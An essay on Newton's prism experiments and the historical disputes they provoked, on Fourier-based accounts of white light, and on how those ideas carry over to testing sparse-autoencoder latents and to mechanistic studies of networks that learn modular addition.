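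Newton also gave the example of a room lit only through panes of many colours. White objects in it look white if they are not too near the glass, and everything else has its usual colour. But the light is still a mixture, since a small hole in the opposite wall will cast an image of the panes, in their proper colours, into a dark room beyond. Newton saw no reason to think the same appearances have a different cause in the open air.

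Newton also argued that Hooke's picture of light as vibration leads naturally to the separation view. The parts of a shining body differ in size, shape and motion, so they should set off vibrations of different sizes, which would be mixed together before any prism separated them. Hooke had complained that an indefinite number of original colours multiplied entities without necessity. Newton used the same principle against him, arguing that if the source already supplies the differences, a second cause in the glass is unnecessary.

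None of this refutes a careful version of Hooke's view. In that version, the sun sends out a uniform pulse, the first refraction turns it into several lasting motions, and their mixture passes every test that sunlight passes. Newton's objection, that this version needs more assumptions and leaves more coincidences unexplained, is strong. The concession about compound motions also raises a difficulty for both men. If a uniform pulse can equally well be described as a sum of many motions, they may have been describing the same light in two ways. Nobody could make that idea exact until there was a mathematics for writing waves as sums.

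### Huygens's white from two colours

Huygens doubted that white needs all the colours. His objection appeared anonymously in *An Extract of a Letter lately written by an ingenious person* (1673). He thought yellow and blue might be enough, and that the other colours were probably only degrees of these two. He proposed casting a prism's colours on a wall, blocking the red and purple ends, and seeing whether the reflected yellow, green and blue would make a sheet of paper look white. He suspected that the brightest part of the yellow might do so alone. He had not tried either experiment, because the idea had only just come to him.

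Huygens also wanted a mechanical explanation of colour, which he thought would be easier to find for two colours than for many. He wrote that without one, Newton had shown only that colours differ in refrangibility, not what they are. Newton replied in *Mr Newtons Answer to Monsieur Hugenius's Letter* (April 1673) that he had never meant to explain what colours consist in, only to show that they are original and unchangeable qualities of the rays. He also disputed that two colours would be easier to explain. Nobody wonders at the endless variety of waves on the sea, he wrote, but waves of only two sizes would be very puzzling.

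Newton said that in a properly dark room the proposed mixture of yellow, green and blue would look green, and the yellow alone would look yellow. He had made white from pairs of colours, such as orange and a full blue, but each colour was itself a mixture. His orange contained red, yellow and some green, and his blue contained violet and the rest of the green, so together they supplied every colour. He compared this to making an orange powder from three powders and a blue powder from three others, then mixing the two into a grey that contains all six.

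Huygens therefore needed a white made from two simple colours. Newton recalled trying all the pairs some years earlier and finding none that was truly white. He no longer remembered the details, so he recommended that others repeat the trial. He was wrong about the result, because some pairs do look white, such as a yellow and a blue from suitable parts of the spectrum.

This mistake did little to weaken Newton's argument, because he had also explained why a white made from two simple colours would not refute it. In the second reply, he required that such a white match other whites "in all other properties" as well as in appearance. He suggested lighting a strip of white paper, a quarter or half an inch broad, with deep blue from one prism and scarlet from another. Seen through a third prism from six or eight yards away, the strip separates into blue and scarlet images with no other colour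 between them. A white made from two simple colours should separate in the same way. A strip in direct sunlight spreads into a continuous series of colours from red to purple, so the two whites must differ in composition.

The argument relies on a rule Newton thought self-evident: no compound colour can be resolved into more simple colours than went into it. The rule was enough to answer Huygens, who was asking which colours make up white. Hooke could have rejected it for sunlight, since on his theory a prism produces many colours from light that contains none. According to *How many colours?*, Newton was always careful after this exchange to distinguish sunlight from white light.

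### Experimenters who saw the colours change

Some experimenters did not get Newton's results. Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian of science, reports that Francis Linus of Liège found the sun's image round when the sky was clear, and blamed Newton's long image on clouds. In 1676 Anthony Lucas, a Jesuit at Liège, repeated the experiment and got a long image. He reports in *A Letter from Liege concerning Mr. Newton's Experiment of the colour'd Spectrum* that with a 60-degree prism the image was never more than three and a half times as long as it was wide, whereas Newton had found it five times as long.

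*Mr. Newton's Answer to the precedent Letter* gives measurements for prisms of several angles, each casting an image two inches broad from a little over 18 feet away. One prism cast an image 7¾ inches long at an angle of 56°10′ and 10⅓ inches long at 63°26′. At 60°24′, close to Lucas's angle, the image was 9½ inches long, nearly five times its breadth. The angle therefore explained only a small part of the disagreement. Newton suggested that Lucas had measured his prism badly, that its sides might be hollow, or that he had missed the faint colours at the ends. Newton did not consider that Lucas's glass might have spread the colours less than his own. Two glasses can bend light about equally and still spread its colours by quite different amounts.

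Lucas also sent Newton several experiments as evidence against the theory itself. In one, he cast two spectra on a wall so that the scarlet of one lay level with the violet of the other, and looked at both through another prism. The two colours still appeared level, although on Newton's theory the violet should have shifted more. Newton told Lucas to examine the crucial experiment first, saying that experiments should be judged by their weight, not their number. He did not go through the objections, but he added that one of Lucas's experiments would, if done properly, be among the best proofs of the theory.

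Decades later the English experimenter J. T. Desaguliers tried nearly the same arrangement and got the opposite result. Newton and Desaguliers, in *An Account of Some Experiments of Light and Colours* (1714), describe a strip of paper lit half red by one prism and half purple by another. Through a third prism, the strip appeared broken in two, but it looked whole when both halves were an equally strong red.

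Other reports challenged the claim that a separated colour never changes. Allchin, in *Newton's Colors*, recounts that the English Jesuits at Liège got some red from refracted violet light. The French physicist Edme Mariotte let part of the violet through a narrow slit, refracted it again, and saw some of it turn red and yellow, and some of his red turned blue and violet. He worked 25 or 30 feet from the prism so that nobody could say the colours lacked room to separate.

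The extra distance did not help, because the sun's overlapping images grow with distance just as fast as the gaps between their centres. Newton and Desaguliers add that bright sky around the sun contributes stray light of every colour. They suggest putting a screen outdoors, ten or twenty feet from the window, with a hole no more than an eighth of an inch wide. The screen would block that sky and most of the sun's disc. In 1713 the editor of the journal *Acta Eruditorum*, who had asked Newton to answer Mariotte, pointed out that the experiment would be decisive only if the whole of a colour changed, because impurity can explain a partial change.

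This failure arises easily, as Desaguliers found when he repeated the two-board experiment. The colours looked unchanged to the naked eye after the second prism, but through a further prism all except parts of the red and violet broke up into new colours. He then used a lens and a very small hole to make a spectrum 30 or 40 times as long as it was broad. Red from this spectrum remained a round red spot through prisms of different angles. In purple light he could read a book through a prism as clearly as without one, whereas in direct sunlight the prism blurred the letters. He showed the experiments to members of the Royal Society and to visitors from the French Academy of Sciences.

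The quality of the glass was another difficulty. Desaguliers found that the white glass usual in prisms was full of veins, which mixed the colours, and he got better results with the greenish glass of telescope lenses. More recently, researchers in the University of Flensburg's *Newtonian Prisms* project repeated the crucial experiment and saw unexpected optical effects in the second spectrum. To understand the failure, they had prisms of seventeenth-century quality made.

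### Schaffer and Shapiro on why the theory won

Historians disagree about what these failures meant for the theory's reception. Simon Schaffer argued in 1989 that nobody could draw Newton's conclusion from the prism experiments until people had agreed which prisms and arrangements to trust. In Allchin's summary of this account, anyone who picks out good prisms because they give Newton's result is arguing in a circle. One example is Giovanni Rizzetti, who in the 1720s set conditions opposite to Newton's, with the second prism not too far from the first and the slit not too narrow. Under these conditions, yellow light turned into red, green and indigo, and the yellow disappeared.

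The reasoning is not entirely circular, though, because an experimenter can measure how well an arrangement separates the colours before trying the second prism. The width of the hole, the apparent size of the sun and the length of the spectrum give the amount of overlap, and Newton's theory predicts more new colours where the overlap is greater. It therefore predicts new colours with a wide slit and a short distance. A yellow that consisted largely of red and green light would even vanish, as Rizzetti's did. This gives a reason to prefer Newton's conditions that is independent of his result, though it does not show that every failed trial had the same cause.

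Shapiro disputes Schaffer's account of how Newton's theory came to be accepted. Schaffer holds that Newton's experiments gained their authority through prolonged controversy and Newton's own power, with a decisive conflict as late as 1716, when Newton answered a challenge that supposedly came from Leibniz. Shapiro argues that acceptance came much earlier, and in places where Newton had little power. Many people repeated the experiments successfully, and few contested them. By 1704, mathematical scientists including Huygens and Leibniz had gradually accepted the theory or parts of it, and wider acceptance on the Continent followed within about ten years. Shapiro also thinks that theory did more than experiment to persuade them. Huygens is difficult for Schaffer to explain, because he objected in 1673 but changed his mind long before Newton had the authority that Schaffer's explanation requires.

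## What Fourier analysis says about the colours in white light

Hooke admitted that white light could be a compound of the motions that make up all the colours, though he saw no need to suppose so. In the nineteenth century, Fourier analysis made this idea precise. It writes a signal as a sum of pure oscillations, each with a single frequency and a constant strength. By then most physicists thought light was a wave. On that view, a simple colour is a pure oscillation, and violet has a higher frequency than red.

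### Oscillations in a pulse that is mostly zero

Suppose a signal lasts four moments, with the value 1 at the first and 0 at the other three, like a single flash. One way to write it is:

(1, 0, 0, 0) = ¼(1, 1, 1, 1) + ¼(1, −1, 1, −1) + ¼(2, 0, −2, 0)

The first pattern on the right is constant, which counts as an oscillation of frequency zero. The second changes sign from each moment to the next, and the third takes all four moments to complete a cycle. At the first moment, the three patterns add up to ¼ + ¼ + ½ = 1. They add up to ¼ + ¼ − ½ = 0 at the third moment and ¼ − ¼ + 0 = 0 at the second and fourth. The pulse "contains" oscillations even at moments when it is zero, because the oscillations cancel there.

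With one more pattern, (0, 1, 0, −1), every list of four numbers can be written as a sum of this kind in exactly one way. Longer signals need more patterns, and a single pulse that never repeats needs a continuous range of frequencies, so the sum becomes an integral. A short enough flash contains every visible frequency at nearly the same strength. If it were that short, even the uniform pulse that Hooke compared to the air in an organ's bellows would contain all the colours, but only in the sense that 12 contains 7 because it equals 7 + 5. We can't tell from the sum how the pulse was produced.

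### Why pure oscillations survive a second pass

Pure oscillations are still special, because many devices cannot turn them into anything else. These devices are linear, meaning that the output for a sum of signals is the sum of the outputs for each signal alone. They also do not change over time, so delaying the input delays the output by the same amount and has no other effect. A piece of glass at rest meets both conditions very closely for ordinary light.

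The output of such a device at any moment is a weighted sum of the input at that moment and at others, with weights that depend only on how far apart the moments are. If the input alternates between 1 and −1, its value one moment ago was minus its present value, and its value two moments ago was the same as now. Every term in the sum is then a fixed multiple of the present value, and so is the total. The output therefore still alternates, though it may be stronger or weaker and its sign may be reversed. An oscillation of any other frequency also keeps its frequency, because adding delayed copies of a sine wave gives another sine wave of the same frequency, but it may come out delayed.

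A signal with only two moments is enough to compare pure oscillations with other parts. Take the signal (3, 1) and a device whose matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). At each moment the device outputs twice the input at that moment plus the input at the other one, so it turns (3, 1) into (7, 5). Two ways of splitting the signal are:

(3, 1) = 2(1, 1) + 1(1, −1)

(3, 1) = (3, 0) + (0, 1)

The first split uses the two pure oscillations that are possible with two moments, one steady and one alternating. The second simply separates the moments. Sending each part through the device on its own, once and then again, gives these results:

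| Part | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1, 1) | 6(1, 1) | 18(1, 1) |
| 1(1, −1) | 1(1, −1) | 1(1, −1) |
| (3, 0) | (6, 3) | (15, 12) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, 5) |

In both splits, the parts add up to the whole at every stage. The first two rows sum to (7, 5) after one pass and (19, 17) after two, and so do the last two rows. The steady part stays steady and the alternating part stays alternating, but (3, 0), which was zero at the second moment, comes out nonzero at both moments. Anyone who took (3, 0) for a simple part would find on the next pass that it was compound, as some of Newton's critics found with their reds and violets.

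No other split of (3, 1) gives parts that all keep their form. A part (a, b) keeps its form only if its output, (2a + b, a + 2b), is a multiple of (a, b). That requires (2a + b)·b = (a + 2b)·a, which simplifies to b² = a². So b must equal a or −a, which makes the part a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1).

### The same parts do not last in every device

The numbers 2 and 1 in the matrix matter little. Any device with rows (p, q) and (q, p) only multiplies the steady part by p + q and the alternating part by p − q. Every linear device whose rule is the same at both moments has this form, so all such devices share the same lasting parts. This weakens the evidence from the variety of Newton's trials with separated colours. If the prisms, films and objects in those trials are all linear and steady over time, pure oscillations will survive every trial, wherever the light came from.

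A different kind of device keeps different parts separate. One with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) doubles the signal at the first moment and leaves it unchanged at the second. It turns (3, 0) into (6, 0) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so the parts that were mixed before now stay separate. But it turns the steady part 2(1, 1) into (4, 2), which is 3(1, 1) + 1(1, −1), adding an alternation that was not in the input.

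Light of one pure frequency leaves a shutter as a burst that also contains neighbouring frequencies, because the shutter lets light through at some moments and blocks it at others. Newton's toothed wheel was a shutter, but it was far too slow for this effect to show. A gap that stays open for a hundredth of a second spreads the frequency by roughly 100 cycles per second, while green light has a frequency of more than 500 trillion cycles per second.

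Nonlinear devices can change one colour into another. Squaring every value, for example, turns the alternating signal (1, −1) into the steady signal (1, 1). Many green laser pointers contain a crystal that turns invisible infrared light green by doubling its frequency. Newton's proposition that a separated colour never changes is false for such a crystal, although it held for everything he tried.

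A device also has to rescale different parts by different amounts to single any of them out. One that triples every signal leaves every possible part intact, so it singles out none of them. Glass can separate colours because light of different frequencies travels through it at different speeds and therefore bends by different amounts, which Newton measured as refrangibility.

Newton's persistence result therefore shows which parts of the light glass acts on separately. These are the pure oscillations, and glass does not act separately on the parts of most other splits. This supports the privilege claim for materials like glass, and even the unit claim for the glass that receives the light. It does not show that the sun emitted the oscillations separately. In the small example, one machine might have produced the steady part of (3, 1) and another the alternating part, or a single machine might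 have sent a pulse of 3 followed by a pulse of 1. The output is (7, 5) in both cases, and the outputs of a second pass would also be identical.

### Whether white light is regular before the prism

In 1845 the French physicists Hippolyte Fizeau and Léon Foucault thought they had evidence about the light source. *Poincaré's Light* (Darrigol, 2012) describes their experiment and the dispute that followed. Fizeau and Foucault sent white light to one point along two paths of different lengths. When the paths differ by more than a few wavelengths, the usual pattern of light and dark fringes disappears. This could be because the light contains many frequencies, whose fringes blur together, or because the source emits irregular waves, so that light from one moment no longer matches light from a little earlier.

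Fizeau and Foucault passed the combined light through a spectroscope, an instrument that spreads light out by frequency, and saw dark bands across the spectrum. If one path delays the light by a time τ, an oscillation of frequency f reaches the point with an amplitude proportional to |1 + e^(2πifτ)|. This equals 2 when the two copies arrive in step and 0 when they arrive half a cycle apart, so there is a dark band at every frequency for which fτ is a whole number plus a half. The number of bands grew with the path difference, and Fizeau and Foucault could still see them at a difference of 7,000 wavelengths. They concluded that the source emits successive waves with "a persistent regularity", since the light seemed to match light emitted thousands of waves earlier.

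Louis Georges Gouy, a physicist in Lyon, rejected this conclusion in 1886. He became interested in the question through speed-of-light measurements in which a toothed wheel chopped the light into bursts. According to the encyclopedia entry *Gouy, Louis-Georges*, he was perhaps the first to suggest that white light is best understood as the result of highly irregular impulses from the source.

Gouy argued that one can write the motion reaching an instrument as a sum of pure oscillations, however the source makes its light. The average brightness at the far end of the instrument is then the sum of the brightnesses that each oscillation would produce alone, so it depends on how strong each oscillation is but not on how the crests of different oscillations line up. Darrigol points out that this result, though easy to derive, surprisingly implies that no optical experiment that measures average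 brightness can decide between two accounts of white light that agree on the strength of each frequency.

The four-moment pulse shows how different two such signals can be. Reversing the sign of its alternating part, without changing the strength of any part, gives:

¼(1, 1, 1, 1) − ¼(1, −1, 1, −1) + ¼(2, 0, −2, 0) = (½, ½, −½, ½)

The original pulse lasts only one moment, while this signal is equally large at all four. Suppose an instrument subtracts from each value the value before it, treating the four moments as a repeating cycle. The instrument turns the pulse into (1, −1, 0, 0) and the other signal into (0, 0, −1, 1). The squares add up to 2 in both cases, so a detector that records only total energy gives the same reading for both. Reading the values one at a time would reveal the difference, but no detector of Gouy's day could follow the individual vibrations of light.

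Gouy therefore held that the dark bands cannot be used to tell whether the source is regular. He wrote that there is regularity in the spectrum, but that "it is the spectral apparatus that produces it", by separating simple motions that had existed only in the analysis until then.

### Poincaré's objection

The mathematician Henri Poincaré defended Fizeau in 1895. A pure oscillation has no beginning or end, so if a spectroscope really separated light into pure oscillations, a lamp seen through it would appear to shine even after it went out. Poincaré saw that this doesn't happen because no spectroscope separates frequencies perfectly. Light from the two edges of its aperture takes different times to reach a given point in the spectrum. The light arriving there at any instant therefore combines only a stretch of the incoming light with some limited duration T, so the point goes dark soon after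 the lamp does.

For a dark band to appear at full strength, two stretches of light of equal duration, offset by the delay τ, must contain that band's frequency equally strongly and in step. Poincaré took the bands to show that light meets this condition, and concluded that its motion has "a certain kind of permanence".

Gouy replied that the spectroscope can separate the bands only if τ is shorter than T. The two stretches then overlap, so they consist partly of the same light. Darrigol agrees with Gouy that Poincaré's condition holds however irregular the light is. To show bands at a path difference of 7,000 wavelengths, a spectroscope must combine more than 7,000 waves' worth of light, and this is enough to produce the match that Fizeau and Foucault had attributed to the source. The British physicists Lord Rayleigh and Arthur Schuster had independently reached the same conclusion, and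 Poincaré did not contest it.

### How a prism makes a train of waves

In 1905 Rayleigh described Gouy's conclusion as generally accepted. In *The Origin of the Prismatic Colours*, reprinted in *Scientific Papers* (Rayleigh, 1912), he wrote that people usually state "too unqualified a form" of the claim that Newton's experiments prove the colours already exist in white light. He thought the Fourier description could answer any question about what a prism does, given the speed of each wavelength in the glass, but that it left people puzzled about how a single pulse could turn into a long series of waves.

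The puzzle is easy to solve for a grating, a surface with many fine, equally spaced lines. When a pulse strikes it, each line sends out a small pulse of its own, and in any given direction these arrive at equal intervals. If the lines are 2 micrometres apart and the pulse strikes them all at once, the small pulses that leave at 15 degrees are about 0.52 micrometres apart, which is the wavelength of green light. At 19 degrees they are about 0.65 micrometres apart, the wavelength of red. The spacing of the lines and the angle produce this regularity, and a grating with more lines produces a longer series of pulses.

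A prism has no such lines, so Rayleigh compared it to a fishing line held still in running water. The line makes waves on the surface, short ones upstream and longer ones downstream, although neither the line nor the stream has a wavelength of its own. Waves of different lengths travel at different speeds, and only those that stay in place relative to the line build up. Similarly, when a pulse of light strikes a prism at a slant, the place where it meets the glass moves along the surface. In each direction inside the glass, waves of one length keep in step with that moving place and reinforce one another, while the rest cancel.

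Rayleigh also calculated how many waves a prism makes from one pulse. The crests of a wave in glass move faster than the group of waves as a whole, so the train grows longer the further the disturbance travels. After it leaves the glass, the number of waves is

N = T × |dμ/dλ|

where T is now the thickness of the glass, μ is its refractive index and λ is the wavelength outside it. If the index changes by 0.04 for each micrometre of wavelength, a prism 5 centimetres thick turns a pulse into a train of about 2,000 waves. A train of 7,000 waves would need about 17.5 centimetres of the same glass. If the index did not vary with wavelength at all, N would be zero and the pulse would come out as a pulse.

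The same number is the prism's resolving power, which measures how small a difference in wavelength it can separate. Green (1912), in *Illustration of the Modus Operandi of the Prism*, infers that light in any part of a spectrum is more homogeneous when the instrument's resolving power is greater. Part of the purity of a separated colour therefore comes from the prism. When Newton improved his spectrum, he separated the colours better and, on this account, also made longer trains of regular waves.

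Physicists could still ask whether two kinds of light differ in the timing of their oscillations, which average brightness does not reveal. Joseph Larmor, a physicist at Cambridge, suggested in 1905 that white light and X-rays differ in this way. Both can be written as sums of simple waves, but he thought that the strength of a narrow band of frequencies stays nearly constant in white light and can be erratic in X-rays. Rayleigh replied the next year by working out how much a band would vary if it consisted of many equal oscillations with random timing. The chance that its intensity exceeds k times the average is e⁻ᵏ, so it would be more than twice the average about 14 per cent of the time.

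Some features of the spectrum do come from the light, however. A linear device that does not change over time can strengthen or weaken a frequency, but it cannot add one that is missing from the light. The device with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the steady signal (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is still steady, and cannot make it alternate. Gases in the sun's outer layers absorb light in many narrow ranges of frequency, leaving dark lines that appear at the same wavelengths whether a prism or a grating spreads the light. The length of each wave train depends on the instrument, but the relative strengths of the frequencies, after correcting for how much of each the instrument lets through, are a property of the light.

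## Carrying the test over to a neural network

A researcher can test a latent much as Newton tested a colour, by adding the parts back together, analysing one part again, blocking it, and repeating the analysis with another instrument. The results mean little unless the researcher has said beforehand what the latent is supposed to be. *Case Study*, which assesses SAE latents against standards of evidence from several sciences, points out that most papers never state what result would count against a label. A label comes from the texts that activate the latent most strongly, so finding the latent active on those texts is no further evidence for the label. *Case Study* suggests two results that would count against labelling a latent "deception". Strengthening the latent might not make the model more deceptive, or an SAE trained from another random start might contain no similar latent.

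A usable claim specifies a layer, a set of inputs and one of the three senses of pre-existence. "The model has a deception feature" specifies none of these. A better claim is that when the model plays a game it can win by lying, setting this latent to zero at layer 20 will make it lie less often and leave its arithmetic unchanged. This is a unit claim, and an experiment could disprove it. The claim that the latent helps reconstruct layer 20's activations during the same games is only a sum claim, which could be true even if the model lied just as often with the latent set to zero.

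Newton's steps correspond to the following checks, in the order in which a practitioner would usually run them:

| Newton's step | Check on a model | What to fix beforehand | Sense at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating that the sun's image should be round | Stating the claim | The layer, the inputs, the predicted effect and the result that would count against it | Sum, privilege or unit |
| Bringing the colours back to white with a lens | Recombination check: put the SAE's sum in place of the activation and run the later layers | How far the model's output may move | Sum |
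| Ruling out the hole, the glass and the width of the sun | Random baseline: repeat the analysis on an untrained network or with random directions | How far the real result must exceed the random one | Privilege |
| Sending one colour through a second prism | Second-decomposition check: analyse one latent again | Which analyser to use, and how much splitting makes a latent compound | Privilege |
| Blocking one colour at the lens | Interception check: remove or change one latent | Which outputs should change, and which should stay the same | Unit |
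| Repeating the separation with other prisms | Second-analyser check: use another seed, size, dataset or method | How similar two latents must be to count as the same | Privilege |

Recombination comes early because the other checks use parts of that sum. The random baseline is run at the same stage, since a good reconstruction means little unless random directions would do worse. Splitting a latent comes before blocking it because removing a compound latent doesn't show which of its components mattered. Training more dictionaries usually takes the most compute, so it comes last, although a researcher who already has several could start there.

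### Five differences between light and activations

Newton could block the red light and leave the violet unchanged because rays of light cross without affecting one another. The parts of an activation, however, do interact, because the layers that receive them are non-linear. Suppose a neuron adds the strengths of two parts, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. If both parts have strength 1, the neuron outputs 1. Removing either part reduces the output to 0, so each part seems responsible for the whole output. But if the second part is already absent, removing the first changes nothing. An interception check therefore measures what a part does when particular other parts are present, and a researcher may have to remove parts in combination to learn more.

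A prism also stays the same whatever light passes through it, although it contributes something to the spectrum, as Rayleigh showed for the length of the wave trains. An SAE's directions, by contrast, are fitted to the activations during training. Suppose two features have directions at right angles and often appear together, each at strength 1. If each has its own latent, the L1 penalty applies to a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing midway between them can produce the same activation at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If the two features appear together often enough, training will favour a latent for the pair, whether or not the pair ever functions as a single unit in the model.

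Changing the design of the SAE can also reveal or hide concepts when nothing in the model has changed. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of SAE suits concepts arranged in a particular way. In an SAE that sets negative strengths to zero, a latent is active for every activation on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. An SAE that keeps the k largest strengths can separate concepts by angle, but it works best if they all take up the same number of dimensions. Real concepts may meet neither condition. Some models arrange the days of the week around a circle in a plane, for example, while other concepts need only a line. Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE that requires neither condition, and it found concepts that the standard types had missed.

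Fourier analysis can split a signal in only one way, but an SAE's dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so the same activation can be decomposed exactly in infinitely many ways. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane sum to zero, so the activation 2d₁ is also 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃, and adding any equal amount to all three strengths gives another decomposition. The sparsest is 2d₁, and Peng and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which a rule like sparsity determines a single dictionary. But the researcher chooses the rule, and the recombination check can't test it because all of these sums add up to exactly the same activation.

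In practice an SAE's sum also leaves an error, and the size of the error is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose an activation is (10, 0.1) and the next layer responds only to the sign of the second number. The reconstruction (10, 0) misses only 0.01% of the squared length, but it loses everything the next layer uses. Newton's separation also left some stray light, but he could predict that its effects would shrink as the separation improved. Part of an SAE's error may be something no list of directions would capture. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a forum post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that such directions may not account for everything a model represents. The author later wrote that "is wrong" would have made a better title.

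Newton measured light in two independent ways. He judged its colour by eye and found its refrangibility from where it landed, and the two agreed all along the spectrum. A latent often has only its label, which is not an independent measure. According to *Case Study*, researchers rarely compare latents with directions found in other ways, such as with probes or from the model's weights. Some latents have a second measure. For example, multiplying the direction labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" by the matrix that turns activations into next-word scores gives higher scores to words related to bridges.

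The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features* proposes a harder test. Someone receives five real SAE latents and five invented ones with similar properties, and must tell them apart without using the dataset. If the model really computes with the real latents, its weights should show signs of having adapted to those directions and not to the invented ones.

### How a small network adds modulo 113

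In at least one trained network, researchers have identified components that account for most of the computation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The network had one layer, with 512 neurons, and was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the other pairs right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

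Their analyser was a Fourier transform, which avoids several of the difficulties that SAEs raise because it isn't fitted to the network and decomposes each signal in exactly one way, with no error. The network represents each input number as a list of 128 numbers, called its embedding. Reading one position in that list across all 113 inputs gives a signal of 113 values, which Fourier analysis can split into a constant and 56 frequencies. Only six frequencies had noticeable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

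At frequency k, the network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Counting up by 113 makes exactly k full turns, so 120 and 7 are at the same angle. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb, and the network has to combine them into the sine and cosine of the sum. The standard identities for this are:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

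sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the output weights then compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and less for every other c. The network adds these values over its five frequencies and chooses the c with the highest total.

A single frequency would not separate right answers from wrong ones well. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because eight steps make almost a whole number of turns. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores removes the false peak. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but its score at frequency 52 is strongly negative.

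Nanda and colleagues could see the first identity in the neurons. The output weights read the neurons almost entirely through ten directions, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each frequency. Along one of the directions for frequency 14, the two largest terms in the activations were

44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb)

The coefficients were nearly equal, as the identity requires, and a single multiple of cos(w(a + b)) explained 93 per cent of the variance along that direction. The figure for the other nine directions was between 93 and 98 per cent. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variance.

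### The loss with and without five frequencies

Nanda and colleagues then ran what amounts to a recombination check and an interception check. They measured the network's loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. A perfect network would have a loss of 0, and one that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

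| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neuron activations | 5.27 |

The network did worse than random guessing when those directions were removed, and slightly better than before when only those directions were kept. The remainder was therefore small and mildly harmful, though an experimenter could not have known it was harmful from its size alone. Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the output one at a time. Removing any of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

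This is unusually good evidence for a unit claim. The experimenters found the frequencies in the embedding, the neurons and the output weights, so they had several measurements that could have conflicted. The prediction was also specific, because the algorithm implies which frequencies should matter and which should not.

The network was using the five frequencies before its answers to new pairs improved. Nanda and colleagues removed these frequencies from the output at each stage of training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, performance on the training pairs depended increasingly on them, although the network still failed on pairs it had not seen. The sudden improvement on new pairs came afterwards, as the network lost its remaining memorised answers.

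Four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starts, had three or four key frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, none of which appears in the original five. In all four, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it. The networks used the same general method, but frequency 14 was a feature of one particular network rather than a requirement of the task. Retraining the network in this way is different from repeating the analysis of one network with another dictionary.

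### Same circles, different arithmetic

Nanda and colleagues showed which components the network used but did not fully explain how the neurons combined them. When they replaced the outputs of the 433 single-frequency neurons with quadratic formulas in sines and cosines, the loss rose by only 3 per cent. The formulas described the neurons' outputs but did not show how a neuron that only sets negative values to zero could produce them.

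Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, soon found that the same circles can support different arithmetic. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was constant. (Attention is the step that moves information from the input numbers to the place where the network gives its answer.) Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary one seemed to add the angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues called the Clock. The other averaged the two points, which gives

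½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2)·(cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

They called this second method the Pizza, because the midpoints lie inside the circle and the network's answer depends on which slice they fall in. Each answer's score is now |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)). When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and the score is zero for every answer.

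Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network. The Pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only that circle and 91.4 per cent with three circles, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A researcher who had only found the circles and shown that the network needed them would not have known which method it used.

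The remaining puzzle was how the neurons turn half the angle, w(a + b)/2, into the whole angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this for Pizza networks. Up to a scale factor that depends on a − b, each neuron receives a cosine wave shifted by an angle φ of its own, sets the negative half to zero, and passes the result on with a weight that depends on 2φ. Over all shifts, this adds up to the integral

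∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)]·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π and ReLU means setting negative values to zero. A real network has a limited number of neurons with roughly evenly spaced shifts, and each supplies one thin rectangle under the curve. Yip and colleagues used this account to prove limits on the layer's error without running every input, and confirmed the pattern in 150 more networks. No single neuron computes the wave that the output needs, which appears only in their sum.

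He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled shifts in simpler networks that add modulo 23. They also proved how the even spacing cancels unwanted terms. The algebra is easiest if each neuron squares its input instead of setting negative values to zero. Its contribution to the score for c is then

[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]²·cos(wc + 2φ)

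Averaged over evenly spaced shifts, this becomes

½·cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2b − c))

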